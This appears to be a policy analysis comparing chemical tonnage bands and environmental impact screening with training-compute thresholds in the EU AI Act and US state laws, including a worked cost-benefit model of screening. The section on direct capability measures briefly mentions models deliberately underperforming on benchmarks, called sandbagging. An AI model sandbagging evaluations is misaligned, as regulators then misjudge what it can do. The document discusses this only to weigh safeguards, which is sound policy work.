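# Tonnage bands, environmental screening and staged testing as precedents for regulating AI by training compute

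## How a cheap measure can trigger expensive tests

Regulators cannot study every case closely, so chemicals law, planning law and AI law use a cheap measurement and require an expensive study only when that measurement is high. For chemicals in the EU, the measurement is the number of tonnes of a substance that a firm makes or imports in a year. For building projects, it is often size. For AI models, it is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The chemical and environmental regimes have run for many years, while the first compute threshold dates from 2023, so anyone designing or judging a compute threshold has much more experience to draw on from those regimes than from AI.

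Regulators screen because they have too many cases to study in full, and a full study of most of them would find nothing of interest. Tests are expensive, and in toxicology they also use up laboratory animals. Expert staff are scarce too. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that when the European Commission was about to gain its powers over AI models in August 2026, the unit that evaluates those models had 36 people. A firm also needs to know whether the duties will apply before it spends its money. It can work that out from a number, but not from an official's later judgement of how risky the product turned out to be.

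A shop that sells alcohol has all the parts of such a system. The law forbids sales to anyone under 18, but the assistant can't tell a customer's exact age by looking, so the shop asks for identification from anyone who looks younger than 25. Apparent age is the *proxy*, an easily observed measure that stands in for actual age. The assistant's glance is the *screen*, the first check that decides who gets a closer look, and 25 is the *threshold*. Checking the identity card is the *determining test*, because its result settles whether the sale goes ahead. A 30-year-old who looks under 25 and has to show a card is a *false positive*, because the screen picked out a customer who was old enough to buy. A 17-year-old who looks 26 is a *false negative* and can buy alcohol without being asked for a card.

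The shop learns of every false positive when it sees the card, but it may never learn of a false negative, because nobody asked for the card. Regulators have the same problem, because the cases a screen lets through produce no test results. Regulators' records therefore contain plenty of evidence about unnecessary tests and very little about missed dangers.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 substances are on the market, 20 of them are dangerous, and a full set of tests costs €1 million per substance. Testing everything would cost €1 billion. A screen that picks out 100 substances, including 15 of the dangerous ones, would cut the bill to €100 million but produce 85 false positives and 5 false negatives. Whether the saving justifies those errors depends mostly on how much harm the five missed substances could do.

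### Tonnes, projects and operations

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (Regulation 1907/2006), requires firms that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The firm, or registrant, submits a dossier of safety data, and its yearly volume determines how much data it must provide. There are four tonnage bands: 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and over 1,000 tonnes. The lowest band requires the data in Annex VII of the regulation, and each higher band adds an annex, so a registrant in the top band must cover Annexes VII to X, according to reachonline.eu's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*. From 10 tonnes, the registrant must also provide a chemical safety report, which assesses the risks of the substance in its known uses. The most expensive tests, in Annexes IX and X, need prior approval. According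 to *REACH registration*, a guide from Northern Ireland's health and safety regulator, HSENI, a registrant who needs a new test from either annex must first send ECHA a testing proposal and wait for approval.

REACH therefore uses tonnage more to scale a firm's duties than to decide whether it has any. At registration, the firm works out its duties from its own production and import figures, so no official has to rule that a substance deserves closer study. Volume sets the initial data requirements, though use and exposure can change the exact list. In a separate procedure called substance evaluation, ECHA and the member states select substances that give cause for concern and can demand further data on them.

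The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, first passed in 1985, leaves more to judgement. An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely significant effects, made before the authorities give consent. The directive has two lists of projects. Those in Annex I always need an EIA. For those in Annex II, each member state decides whether one is needed by setting thresholds, examining projects case by case, or both. The European Commission's *Guidance on EIA Screening* (2001) lists about 21 categories of project in Annex I and about 80 in Annex II, based on the 1997 version of the law. Directive 2011/92/EU has since replaced that version but kept the two lists.

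In a case-by-case examination, the authority weighs the project's characteristics, the sensitivity of its location and its potential impacts, then publishes a screening decision on whether the project needs an EIA. Some countries used their freedom to settle most projects with fixed lists, so officials rarely had to examine one individually, as the Commission's guidance describes. Others normally examined projects individually. Few countries set a size below which a project never needed a study, and even there exceptions could apply, for instance in sensitive locations. A small project beside a protected wetland may need an EIA even though it falls below a size threshold, and the directive gives officials a way to catch such false negatives.

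An environmental impact assessment is a weaker determining test than an identity card check. The authority must consider the results when it decides whether to grant consent, but a bad result does not by itself stop the project.

The EU AI Act uses a legal presumption to link training compute to additional duties. Its Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks. All providers of such models have some duties, including on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, have further duties. Under Article 51, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

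Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. To reach 10^25 operations, a developer would have to run roughly a thousand of these chips for a year.

The Act lets both providers and the Commission challenge what the threshold implies about a model. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as the number of users and the quality and quantity of the training data. Article 55 requires the provider of any model in the systemic-risk class to run model evaluations, assess and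 mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, about four months into enforcement, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

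### Compute thresholds in American law

The United States was the first country to put a compute threshold into force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and what they found in red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order was aimed at future systems, and Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington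 University law journal.

State laws still use the number. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no additional test of $100 million in compute costs, though some summaries, such as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), mention one. Illinois adopted the same threshold in July 2026 and also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not.

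| Law | Compute threshold | Further condition for the fullest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer's yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Developer counts as "large" | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
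| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | None | Revoked |

The dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In California and New York, a developer that crosses the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish some basic facts about its model (release date, languages, intended uses), report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", which also meets the revenue condition, must take on the more expensive duties of publishing a safety framework and summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. In the EU, compute alone is enough to trigger the expensive duties.

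The state laws also leave the content of the tests largely to the companies. A large developer picks its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it has to describe how it sets them, how it checks a model against them, and what precautions it takes based on the results. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), California deliberately lets companies design the safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in verifying it.

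Congress may override these thresholds. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. In September, a Senate draft combined a similar override with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Compute as an initial filter

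Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest argument for building AI law this way. They argue that a measure for deciding who falls under a law should be easy to take, available early and hard to dispute, while a measure for deciding what precautions a model needs should track the danger closely. They find no measure that serves both purposes well.

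Training compute is easy to measure early. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing any trade secrets. But compute is a poor measure of risk, because the two are linked only through several loose correlations. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can actually do, come much closer to measuring the risk. However, they take effort and need a trained model, which is too late for any duty that should apply during training.

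Heim and Koessler conclude that the strength of a duty should match the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude proxy should trigger duties that are fairly inexpensive and easy to reverse, and regulators should impose costly, irreversible ones only on better evidence. Compute therefore serves as an "initial filter". A developer whose planned model will cross the threshold tells the regulator, secures the weights as a precaution, and tests the model for dangerous abilities such as automated hacking. The developer may drop the precautions if the tests find little, but if they find a lot, the law requires mitigations based on the findings. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same view and calls the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

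They expect most AI rules not to depend on compute at all, because a hiring system can be unfair, or a copyright breached, at any level of compute. As an exception to their main principle, they think a regulator may attach firm requirements directly to a threshold if it is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies.

Existing law only partly fits the argument that precautions should depend on test results. California's statute comes close, because precautions are supposed to follow from capability assessments, though developers set their own criteria. The EU AI Act imposes a duty to mitigate systemic risk on every model in its systemic-risk class, and most models will enter that class because of their training compute. Heim and Koessler read this duty loosely, suggesting that the Act's code of practice can specify which mitigations go with which test results. This reading relies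 heavily on the code, which still has no formal technical standards to supplement it. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not even requested such standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

The AI Act also partly departs from the principle that crude proxies should trigger only cheap duties, because compute normally triggers serious capability evaluations, which are not cheap. The defence has to be that the cost is small for the firms that pay it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a single training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, in 2024 prices, and a firm with that kind of budget can presumably afford some testing. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about false positives.

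Better evaluations can't correct a compute threshold's false negatives, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never sent for evaluation. Hooker, in a 2024 paper to which Heim and Koessler reply, questions whether compute tracks risk well enough to serve as a trigger and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. California's legislators partly acknowledged the problem in SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

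### Earlier comparisons with chemical and environmental law

Heim and Koessler give brief examples of other fields that screen in the same way. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk at a contaminated site, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and makes a thorough assessment only if it does. Screening by compute is similar, but compute is a less direct measure of risk. The concentration of a poison in soil already measures exposure to the harmful thing, while a count of arithmetic operations is several steps further from any harm. Their other examples are closer to AI in this respect. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users, and EU data protection law calls for an impact assessment when an organisation processes personal data on a large scale.

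A 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI*, uses REACH as its model. Companies would register AI systems with a standard set of documents, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs, as registrants of the same chemical do. The post presents this as a thought experiment and does not claim to be detailed research. It leaves out the tonnage bands and would apply the duties to chosen applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, whatever their scale. The author was attracted to REACH's system for sharing test data, which AI law has so far not copied.

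Environmental assessment has had more influence on AI policy, through proposals for algorithmic impact assessments. In these, an organisation would study an automated system's likely effects on people before using it. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed in 2017 that American police forces publish "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting predictive software, modelled on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have prepared since the 1970s. In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, worked out a version for public agencies in general, with public notice and a chance to comment. Both proposals borrow mainly the study and the practice of making it public. They deal with government decisions about individuals, where the use of a system matters far more than the compute behind it, so Selbst and Reisman's group had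 little reason to ask whether a size threshold picks out the right cases. Heim and Koessler do rely on such a threshold. They cite the older regimes as evidence that lawmakers accept the method, but they don't examine how many dangerous cases those screens missed or how firms behaved near the threshold.

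## What tonnage, project size and training compute each stand for

A chemical's risk depends on both its capacity to do damage, which toxicologists call *hazard*, and people's contact with it, which they call *exposure*. Bleach in a sealed bottle is hazardous but poses little risk until somebody opens it. A simple measure usually tracks either hazard or exposure, so a regulator who picks one needs the expensive tests to measure the other.

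Tonnage stands for exposure, because the more of a substance firms sell, the more of it usually reaches workers, customers and rivers. The link is loose, since a factory may make 2,000 tonnes of a chemical and use it all inside sealed equipment, while five tonnes of another go into a spray that people breathe in at home. Tonnage also gives almost no information about toxicity, and some substances do harm at tiny volumes. Under REACH, the tests that tonnage triggers provide information about hazard. The chemical safety report, where the law requires one, then compares that hazard with the expected exposure.

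The size of a building project stands for the scale of its effects. A 200-hectare quarry destroys more habitat than a two-hectare one, but the damage also depends on what lived there before. Irish law once exempted certain projects below a set size from environmental assessment. The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), partly because even a small project can do significant damage in a particularly sensitive place, as the environmental news service edie reported. A project of any size may now need an assessment, according to an answer given in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2024).

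Training compute stands for a model's capability. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three correlations. First, more compute lowers a model's *loss*, the error in its predictions, in a regular pattern that researchers describe with *scaling laws*. Second, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, but less smoothly. For example, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Third, greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but risk also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

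An ability to write malicious software is a property of the model, much as toxicity is a property of a molecule. Compute is therefore closer to a measure of hazard than of exposure. Heim and Koessler argue that compute also partly indicates exposure, because people use capable models more widely and rely on them more. But price and marketing affect use too, and a cheap model built into a popular phone may have far more users than the most capable one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, lists among the main weaknesses of compute that it does not measure how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

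### Screening for hazard twice

REACH screens chemicals by exposure and then tests them for hazard, so its two steps cover both parts of the risk. In AI law, both steps address hazard, first through a predictor of it and then through evaluations. The evaluations can correct errors in the screening about capability, but a developer could complete both steps without anyone finding out how many people use the model, or for what.

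This matters little for some dangers. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a single malicious user may be enough, and a thief could steal the model before it has any users at all. For these cases, which the compute thresholds mainly target, a regulator has good reason to look for hazard first.

It matters much more for harms that build up over many ordinary conversations. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), give the example of a chatbot that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it. One such answer changes very little, but millions could shift public opinion, even if the chatbot isn't especially capable. They think it implausible that wide use alone would cause a catastrophe, but almost certain that harms of this kind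 are already occurring.

The AI Act does leave room for screening on use. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act, allows a model to be classed as a systemic risk because of its "reach" as well as its capabilities. Annex XIII lists reach among the criteria the European Commission considers when it classifies a model itself, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Unlike the compute threshold, these criteria take effect only when the Commission decides to classify a model.

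Classification might also achieve little for a widely used but unremarkable model. The draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined singled out four types of systemic risk, all from frontier capabilities. Some of its duties, such as protecting the model's weights, would do little to reduce bias. The duty to document risks was general enough that a provider could choose to include tests for bias.

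### The three measures compared

| | Tonnage | Project size | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Exposure | Magnitude of effects | Capability, a form of hazard |
| When a firm can measure it | Each year, from production and import figures | At the planning stage | Roughly before training, more closely afterwards |
| Who reports it | Registrant | Firm proposing the project | Developer of the model |
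| Who can verify it | Inspectors, from company and customs records | Planning authority, from the plans and the site | Companies that rent out chips, in principle |
| Whether it changes after market entry or consent | Yes, with sales | Little, unless the owner extends the project | Little, though capability may rise |
| What it costs a firm to reduce it | Lost sales | A smaller project | Lower capability, unless better methods make up for it |

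As of April 2026, regulators relied on the compute figures that developers reported and did not yet have an independent technical way to check them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The row on market entry shows another weakness of training compute as a proxy. A chemical firm that triples its sales also triples its tonnage, so tonnage keeps tracking exposure. A model's training compute stays almost the same after its main training run, even though its capabilities may change. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements, such as further training on selected examples, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. This further training, called fine-tuning, typically adds only about 1% to the compute count. Developers can also let a finished model use more computation on each answer, known as *inference compute*, which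 adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screen of models in training but cannot govern what happens to them afterwards.

### How well compute predicts capability

Heim and Koessler compare 11 possible measures on seven features and present the result as a first-pass ranking, based more on judgement than data. They rate compute "medium" for correlation with risk, but "high" for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention, ease of outside verification and correlation with cost. They rate capability evaluations "medium to high" for correlation with risk, but these are easier to game than compute.

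The correlation between compute and cost matters because small firms that can't afford a training run above the threshold don't have to pay for the evaluations.

Critics mostly dispute that training compute correlates with risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, Hooker found that a growing number of large models scored below the best small one over two years. She attributes much of this to better data and training methods. For instance, developers who remove duplicates and poor-quality text from the training data need less compute to get the same result.

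These comparisons overstate the gap in compute, because parameters are only one component of it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute as Llama (roughly 4 × 10^24 operations against 7 × 10^23), although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. Hooker's point still holds, since the newer model outperformed the older one with less compute. But both models are well below the EU's threshold, and they came out about seven months apart, when methods were improving fast.

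Defenders of compute thresholds reply that they are mainly interested in the most advanced models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but says that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1, for example, had roughly equal capabilities and similar amounts of training compute. On this view, a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model trained with more compute than any before it.

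Much of the disagreement depends on whether a regulator wants to find the first model with a dangerous ability or every model with it. Compute is fairly good for finding the first but much worse for finding every one, because later developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Hooker would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone, which might be better for finding every such model but would lose some of the simplicity that makes compute attractive.

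The growth of inference compute could weaken the correlation even at the frontier. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, gained much of its ability by working through problems at length before answering. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a draft of the California report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) reply that the two kinds of compute work together, and that a model with more training compute tends to do better with any fixed amount of inference compute. If so, training compute can still rank models that use the same amount of inference compute, but a smaller model that uses more of it may outperform a larger one.

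### Whether firms will economise on compute

Dean Ball, a policy writer, makes a different objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. US banking law imposes stricter rules on larger banks, but banks generally still want to grow. Compute is a cost, so AI developers would try to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Chemicals differ from compute in the same way, since a firm that cuts its tonnage to avoid a test loses sales, while a developer that trains more efficiently saves money and may also avoid the test.

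Heim and Koessler reply that a developer can't choose to use less compute and keep the same capabilities, because with any given method a smaller training run produces a weaker model. They regard more efficient methods as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. That may be fair to the developer, but the regulator still misses a capable model if a more efficient method keeps its training compute below the threshold.

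A better reply to Ball is that the leading companies have not made their training runs smaller. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, even as methods became more efficient. Developers seem to have used the compute they saved to train more capable models. Ball's argument applies better to smaller firms, which have less money for chips and can copy published methods.

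In a later essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball accepts compute thresholds as a temporary way to get the leading companies to tell the government about their plans, but he objects to using them for rules that impose real costs. His view is close to Heim and Koessler's, that crude proxies should trigger inexpensive duties, though they would include capability evaluations among those duties and Ball would not.

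### Whether to regulate the model at all

Some legal scholars doubt that the model is the right thing to measure. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, each with its own risks. All that these uses have in common is the technical properties of the model, such as its compute, and those are poor guides to what may go wrong. A compute threshold would miss a cheap bot that spreads misinformation, yet it could take in a harmless climate model. (The climate model is a weaker example, because the thresholds in the EU and California apply only to general-purpose or broadly capable models.)

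Wang and colleagues cite European law on genetically modified crops as a warning. The law targeted plants altered with one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations that can produce similar commercial traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Compute thresholds could have a similar effect if developers found other ways to reach the same capabilities.

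Wang and colleagues would still allow technical proxies as a last resort, where rules about uses and consequences are impractical for the risk in question. The risk must also be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. They discuss engineered pandemics as a possible case, since it may be too late to act once the harm has occurred. Their argument therefore leaves some room for compute thresholds for catastrophic risks, but very little for thresholds for bias or misinformation.

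*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) agrees with Heim and Koessler that a crude proxy is good enough for a light requirement, such as registering a model with the government. The paper argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until public agencies can evaluate models well themselves.

### Number of users

The closest AI equivalent of tonnage is the number of people who use a model. To measure it, Röttger and colleagues propose that any company offering a model through a website, an app or a programming interface report each month how many people had sent the model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up each model's figures across all the companies that offer it. Röttger and colleagues expect that a suitable reporting threshold would be in the thousands of users and would cover hundreds of companies. They think a model's reach should count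 towards systemic risk only when it has millions of users.

The regulator would depend on the companies to report how many people in the EU use a model each month. Downloads and online mentions only show how popular a model is. Surveys don't work well either, because users often don't know which version of a model is answering them. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand monthly reports.

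Counting users would also miss people who run a downloaded model privately and people who read an AI-written article without using the model that wrote it. Tonnage is broader, since a tonne of solvent counts whether it ends up with a customer or in a river. The bigger drawback is that a company can't count users before release, so the number of users can add to compute as a screen but can't replace it for precautions during training. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the two to find the most widely used models.

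### Direct measures of capability

A regulator could also measure capability directly instead of using a proxy. In another study for the JRC, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose combining scores from several benchmarks, or standard tests, into one weighted figure. The regulator would choose a reference model to set the threshold, and experts would update the method every six months. A companion study, the JRC's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding a second trigger based on tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

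Transformer objects that start-ups could not afford to run dangerous-capability evaluations on every new model, and that most of the effort would go into models that pose no risk. This is a strong argument against requiring full evaluations from everyone, but a weaker one against requiring a short set of standard benchmarks, which many developers already run. These benchmarks could serve as an intermediate screen between training compute and the full evaluation.

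Manipulation is harder to deal with. A developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Hobbhahn and colleagues include safeguards against strategic underperformance by companies. Compute is less vulnerable to manipulation because using less of it normally makes the model worse at everything.

*Effective compute* is a compromise between the two approaches. It adjusts the raw count of operations for more efficient methods, so halving the operations while doubling the efficiency leaves the figure unchanged. Heim and Koessler consider it highly promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure efficiency, and outsiders would need confidential details of a developer's methods to check the result.

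### Size of the developer

Revenue and staff numbers are easy to find and show whether a firm can afford the tests. But they are poor guides to what its models can do, because a small laboratory may build a dangerous model and a large retailer may train only harmless ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that general thresholds based on the developer are undesirable, and Arnold and Bernardo agree that compute is preferable, ideally combined with capability thresholds.

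But the report also advises against using compute alone, and California's SB 53 combines it with a revenue condition. High revenue may roughly indicate how widely customers use a firm's products, but the firm could earn it from a business unrelated to AI. The condition can also only narrow the group of firms that already meet the compute threshold, so a widely used model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside the law however much its developer earns.

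## Where to put the thresholds

Lowering a threshold sends more cases to the expensive test and misses fewer dangerous ones. How low to set it depends on how many more dangerous cases the extra tests would find and how much harm those cases would have done. Economists and toxicologists have used short algebra to work this out since the 1980s, but lawmakers have mostly chosen their thresholds in other ways.

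### When a test is worth its cost

*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are dangerous. A screen's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. The determining test has a sensitivity too, because even a thorough study misses some dangers. The calculation also uses the cost of one test and the loss from a miss, which is the harm that detecting the danger would have prevented.

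Take one case with a probability *p* of being dangerous. Testing it costs *C*. The test finds something only if the danger is there (probability *p*) and the test then detects it (probability *s*), so the chance of a find is *p* × *s*. A find avoids a loss of *L*. On average, then, testing this case saves *p* × *s* × *L*, and it is worth doing if that comes to more than *C*. Dividing both sides by *s* × *L* gives the rule:

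*p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*)

Suppose a test costs €1 million and detects 80% of dangers, and a missed danger would cost €100 million. A case is then worth testing if it has more than a 1.25% chance of being dangerous. If a missed danger would cost €1 billion, that threshold drops to 0.125%.

A screen helps because it sorts cases by that probability. In an invented example, developers release 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so prevalence is 2%. A compute threshold flags 90% of the dangerous models (18) and 5% of the 980 harmless ones (49), and these 67 models are tested. The test detects 80% of the 18 dangerous models, or 14.4 on average, leaving 5.6 dangerous models on the market.

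If the regulator lowers the threshold so that the screen flags 98% of the dangerous models and 25% of the harmless ones, the result is about 198 more tests but only 1.3 more dangerous models found.

| Invented example | Tests | Dangerous models found | Missed | Extra tests per extra find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 67 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Lower threshold | 265 | 15.7 | 4.3 | 154 |
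| Test everything | 1,000 | 16.0 | 4.0 | about 2,300 |

The figures in the last column should be compared with the loss from a miss. If that loss is 100 times the cost of a test, only the higher threshold is worth its cost. At 1,000 times, the lower threshold is too, but testing everything still isn't. Averages can mislead here, because the lower threshold produces one find for every 17 tests overall, but each find it adds to those from the higher threshold takes 154 tests.

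The example also shows the value of a screen. With a loss of €100 million and no screen, the regulator should test all 1,000 models, because 2% of them are dangerous, which is above the 1.25% needed to justify testing. With the screen, testing the 933 models below the higher threshold would be wasteful, since only about 0.2% of them are dangerous.

Most of the misses, though, come from the test rather than the screen. Under the higher threshold, the screen misses two dangerous models and the test misses another 3.6. Raising the test's detection rate from 80% to 90% would catch 1.8 more dangerous models with no extra tests, while lowering the threshold would catch fewer than that with 198 extra tests. A better test may cost more, but anyone who wants fewer misses should consider improving the test before lowering the threshold.

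The number of tests needed for each find also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only two of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same screen would lead to about 52 tests and 1.4 finds, or 36 tests per find instead of five.

### The numbers that regulators don't have

The rule assumes that detecting a problem prevents the whole loss and that the test never flags a harmless product. Both assumptions are easy to relax in the formula. If the remedy works only half the time, *L* is half as large, and if the test sometimes raises false alarms, their expected cost is added to *C*.

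*L* is much harder to estimate. An agency can put a rough price on skin rashes or a polluted stream. For a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, plausible estimates differ by factors of thousands, and an official could justify almost any threshold by choosing among them. The probability *p* is also uncertain, most of all just below the threshold, where nobody has tested anything.

If the loss is large enough, nearly everything is worth testing under the rule, and the limit becomes staff and laboratory time instead of money. A regulator that can handle only 60 cases should then rank them by expected loss and test the top 60. Because that threshold depends on the regulator's capacity, it should fall if the regulator hires more people, and the cases below it are not necessarily safe.

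Economists call this a *value of information* analysis, because it values a test by how much it improves later decisions. The economist Lester Lave and the public health scientist Gilbert Omenn applied it to cancer testing in the 1980s, when the standard method was to dose rats and mice for most of their lives and then look for tumours. In *Information Value of the Rodent Bioassay* (1988), they and two colleagues concluded that this test had not been worth its cost for almost all the chemicals tested by then. It took years, and its results were an uncertain guide to cancer in humans, so in the terms above *s* was too low to justify the cost.

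More recently, the US Environmental Protection Agency added time to the calculation. In a case study, it compared a quick method, which measures gene activity in rats after five days of dosing, with the conventional process of longer animal studies and a full assessment. The quick method gives a less certain answer but was usually the better choice, because people's exposure to the chemical continues for years while the conventional assessment is under way. But when an AI developer tests a model before release, the public isn't using it yet, so a slow test mainly delays the launch. The case for a quick but rough test therefore rests more on the developer's costs than on public safety.

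### How the EU arrived at one tonne

Before REACH, the EU regulated chemicals differently depending on when they came onto the market. Firms could keep selling the more than 100,000 substances on the market by September 1981 with few testing duties, unless the authorities singled one out. For a new substance, a firm had to notify the authorities and supply some test data from just 10 kilograms a year, with fuller requirements from one tonne.

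The rule above doesn't justify such a gap. A substance isn't less likely to be toxic because firms were already selling it in 1981, and the old substances made up nearly all of the volume on the market. The arrangement also gave firms a reason to stay with an old, untested chemical when a new one might have been safer. REACH, in force since 2007, replaced both regimes with a single threshold of one tonne. This raised the threshold for new substances a hundredfold and introduced one for old substances, which had effectively had none.

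In its 2001 white paper on chemicals policy, the European Commission estimated that about 30,000 existing substances exceeded one tonne a year and about 5,000 exceeded 100 tonnes. Roughly two-thirds of the 30,000 were in the lowest band, from 1 to 10 tonnes. About 5,000 were between 10 and 100 tonnes, and those above 100 tonnes were split fairly evenly between the top two bands. So each step down in tonnage brought in more substances than the one before, and the last step, from 10 tonnes to one, about tripled the total. (The Commission guessed high. By the final registration deadline for existing substances, in 2018, firms had registered about 21,500 substances, new ones included.)

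That last step caused much of the argument, since it covered the most substances and the least volume. In 2005, the UK Presidency of the EU's Council of ministers proposed, in a compromise draft titled *REACH*, to screen the lowest band a second time. A firm would use what it already knew about its substance's properties, uses and likely exposure to check it against a short list of warning signs. If the substance matched, the firm would supply the basic set of test data; otherwise, it would hand over only the information it had.

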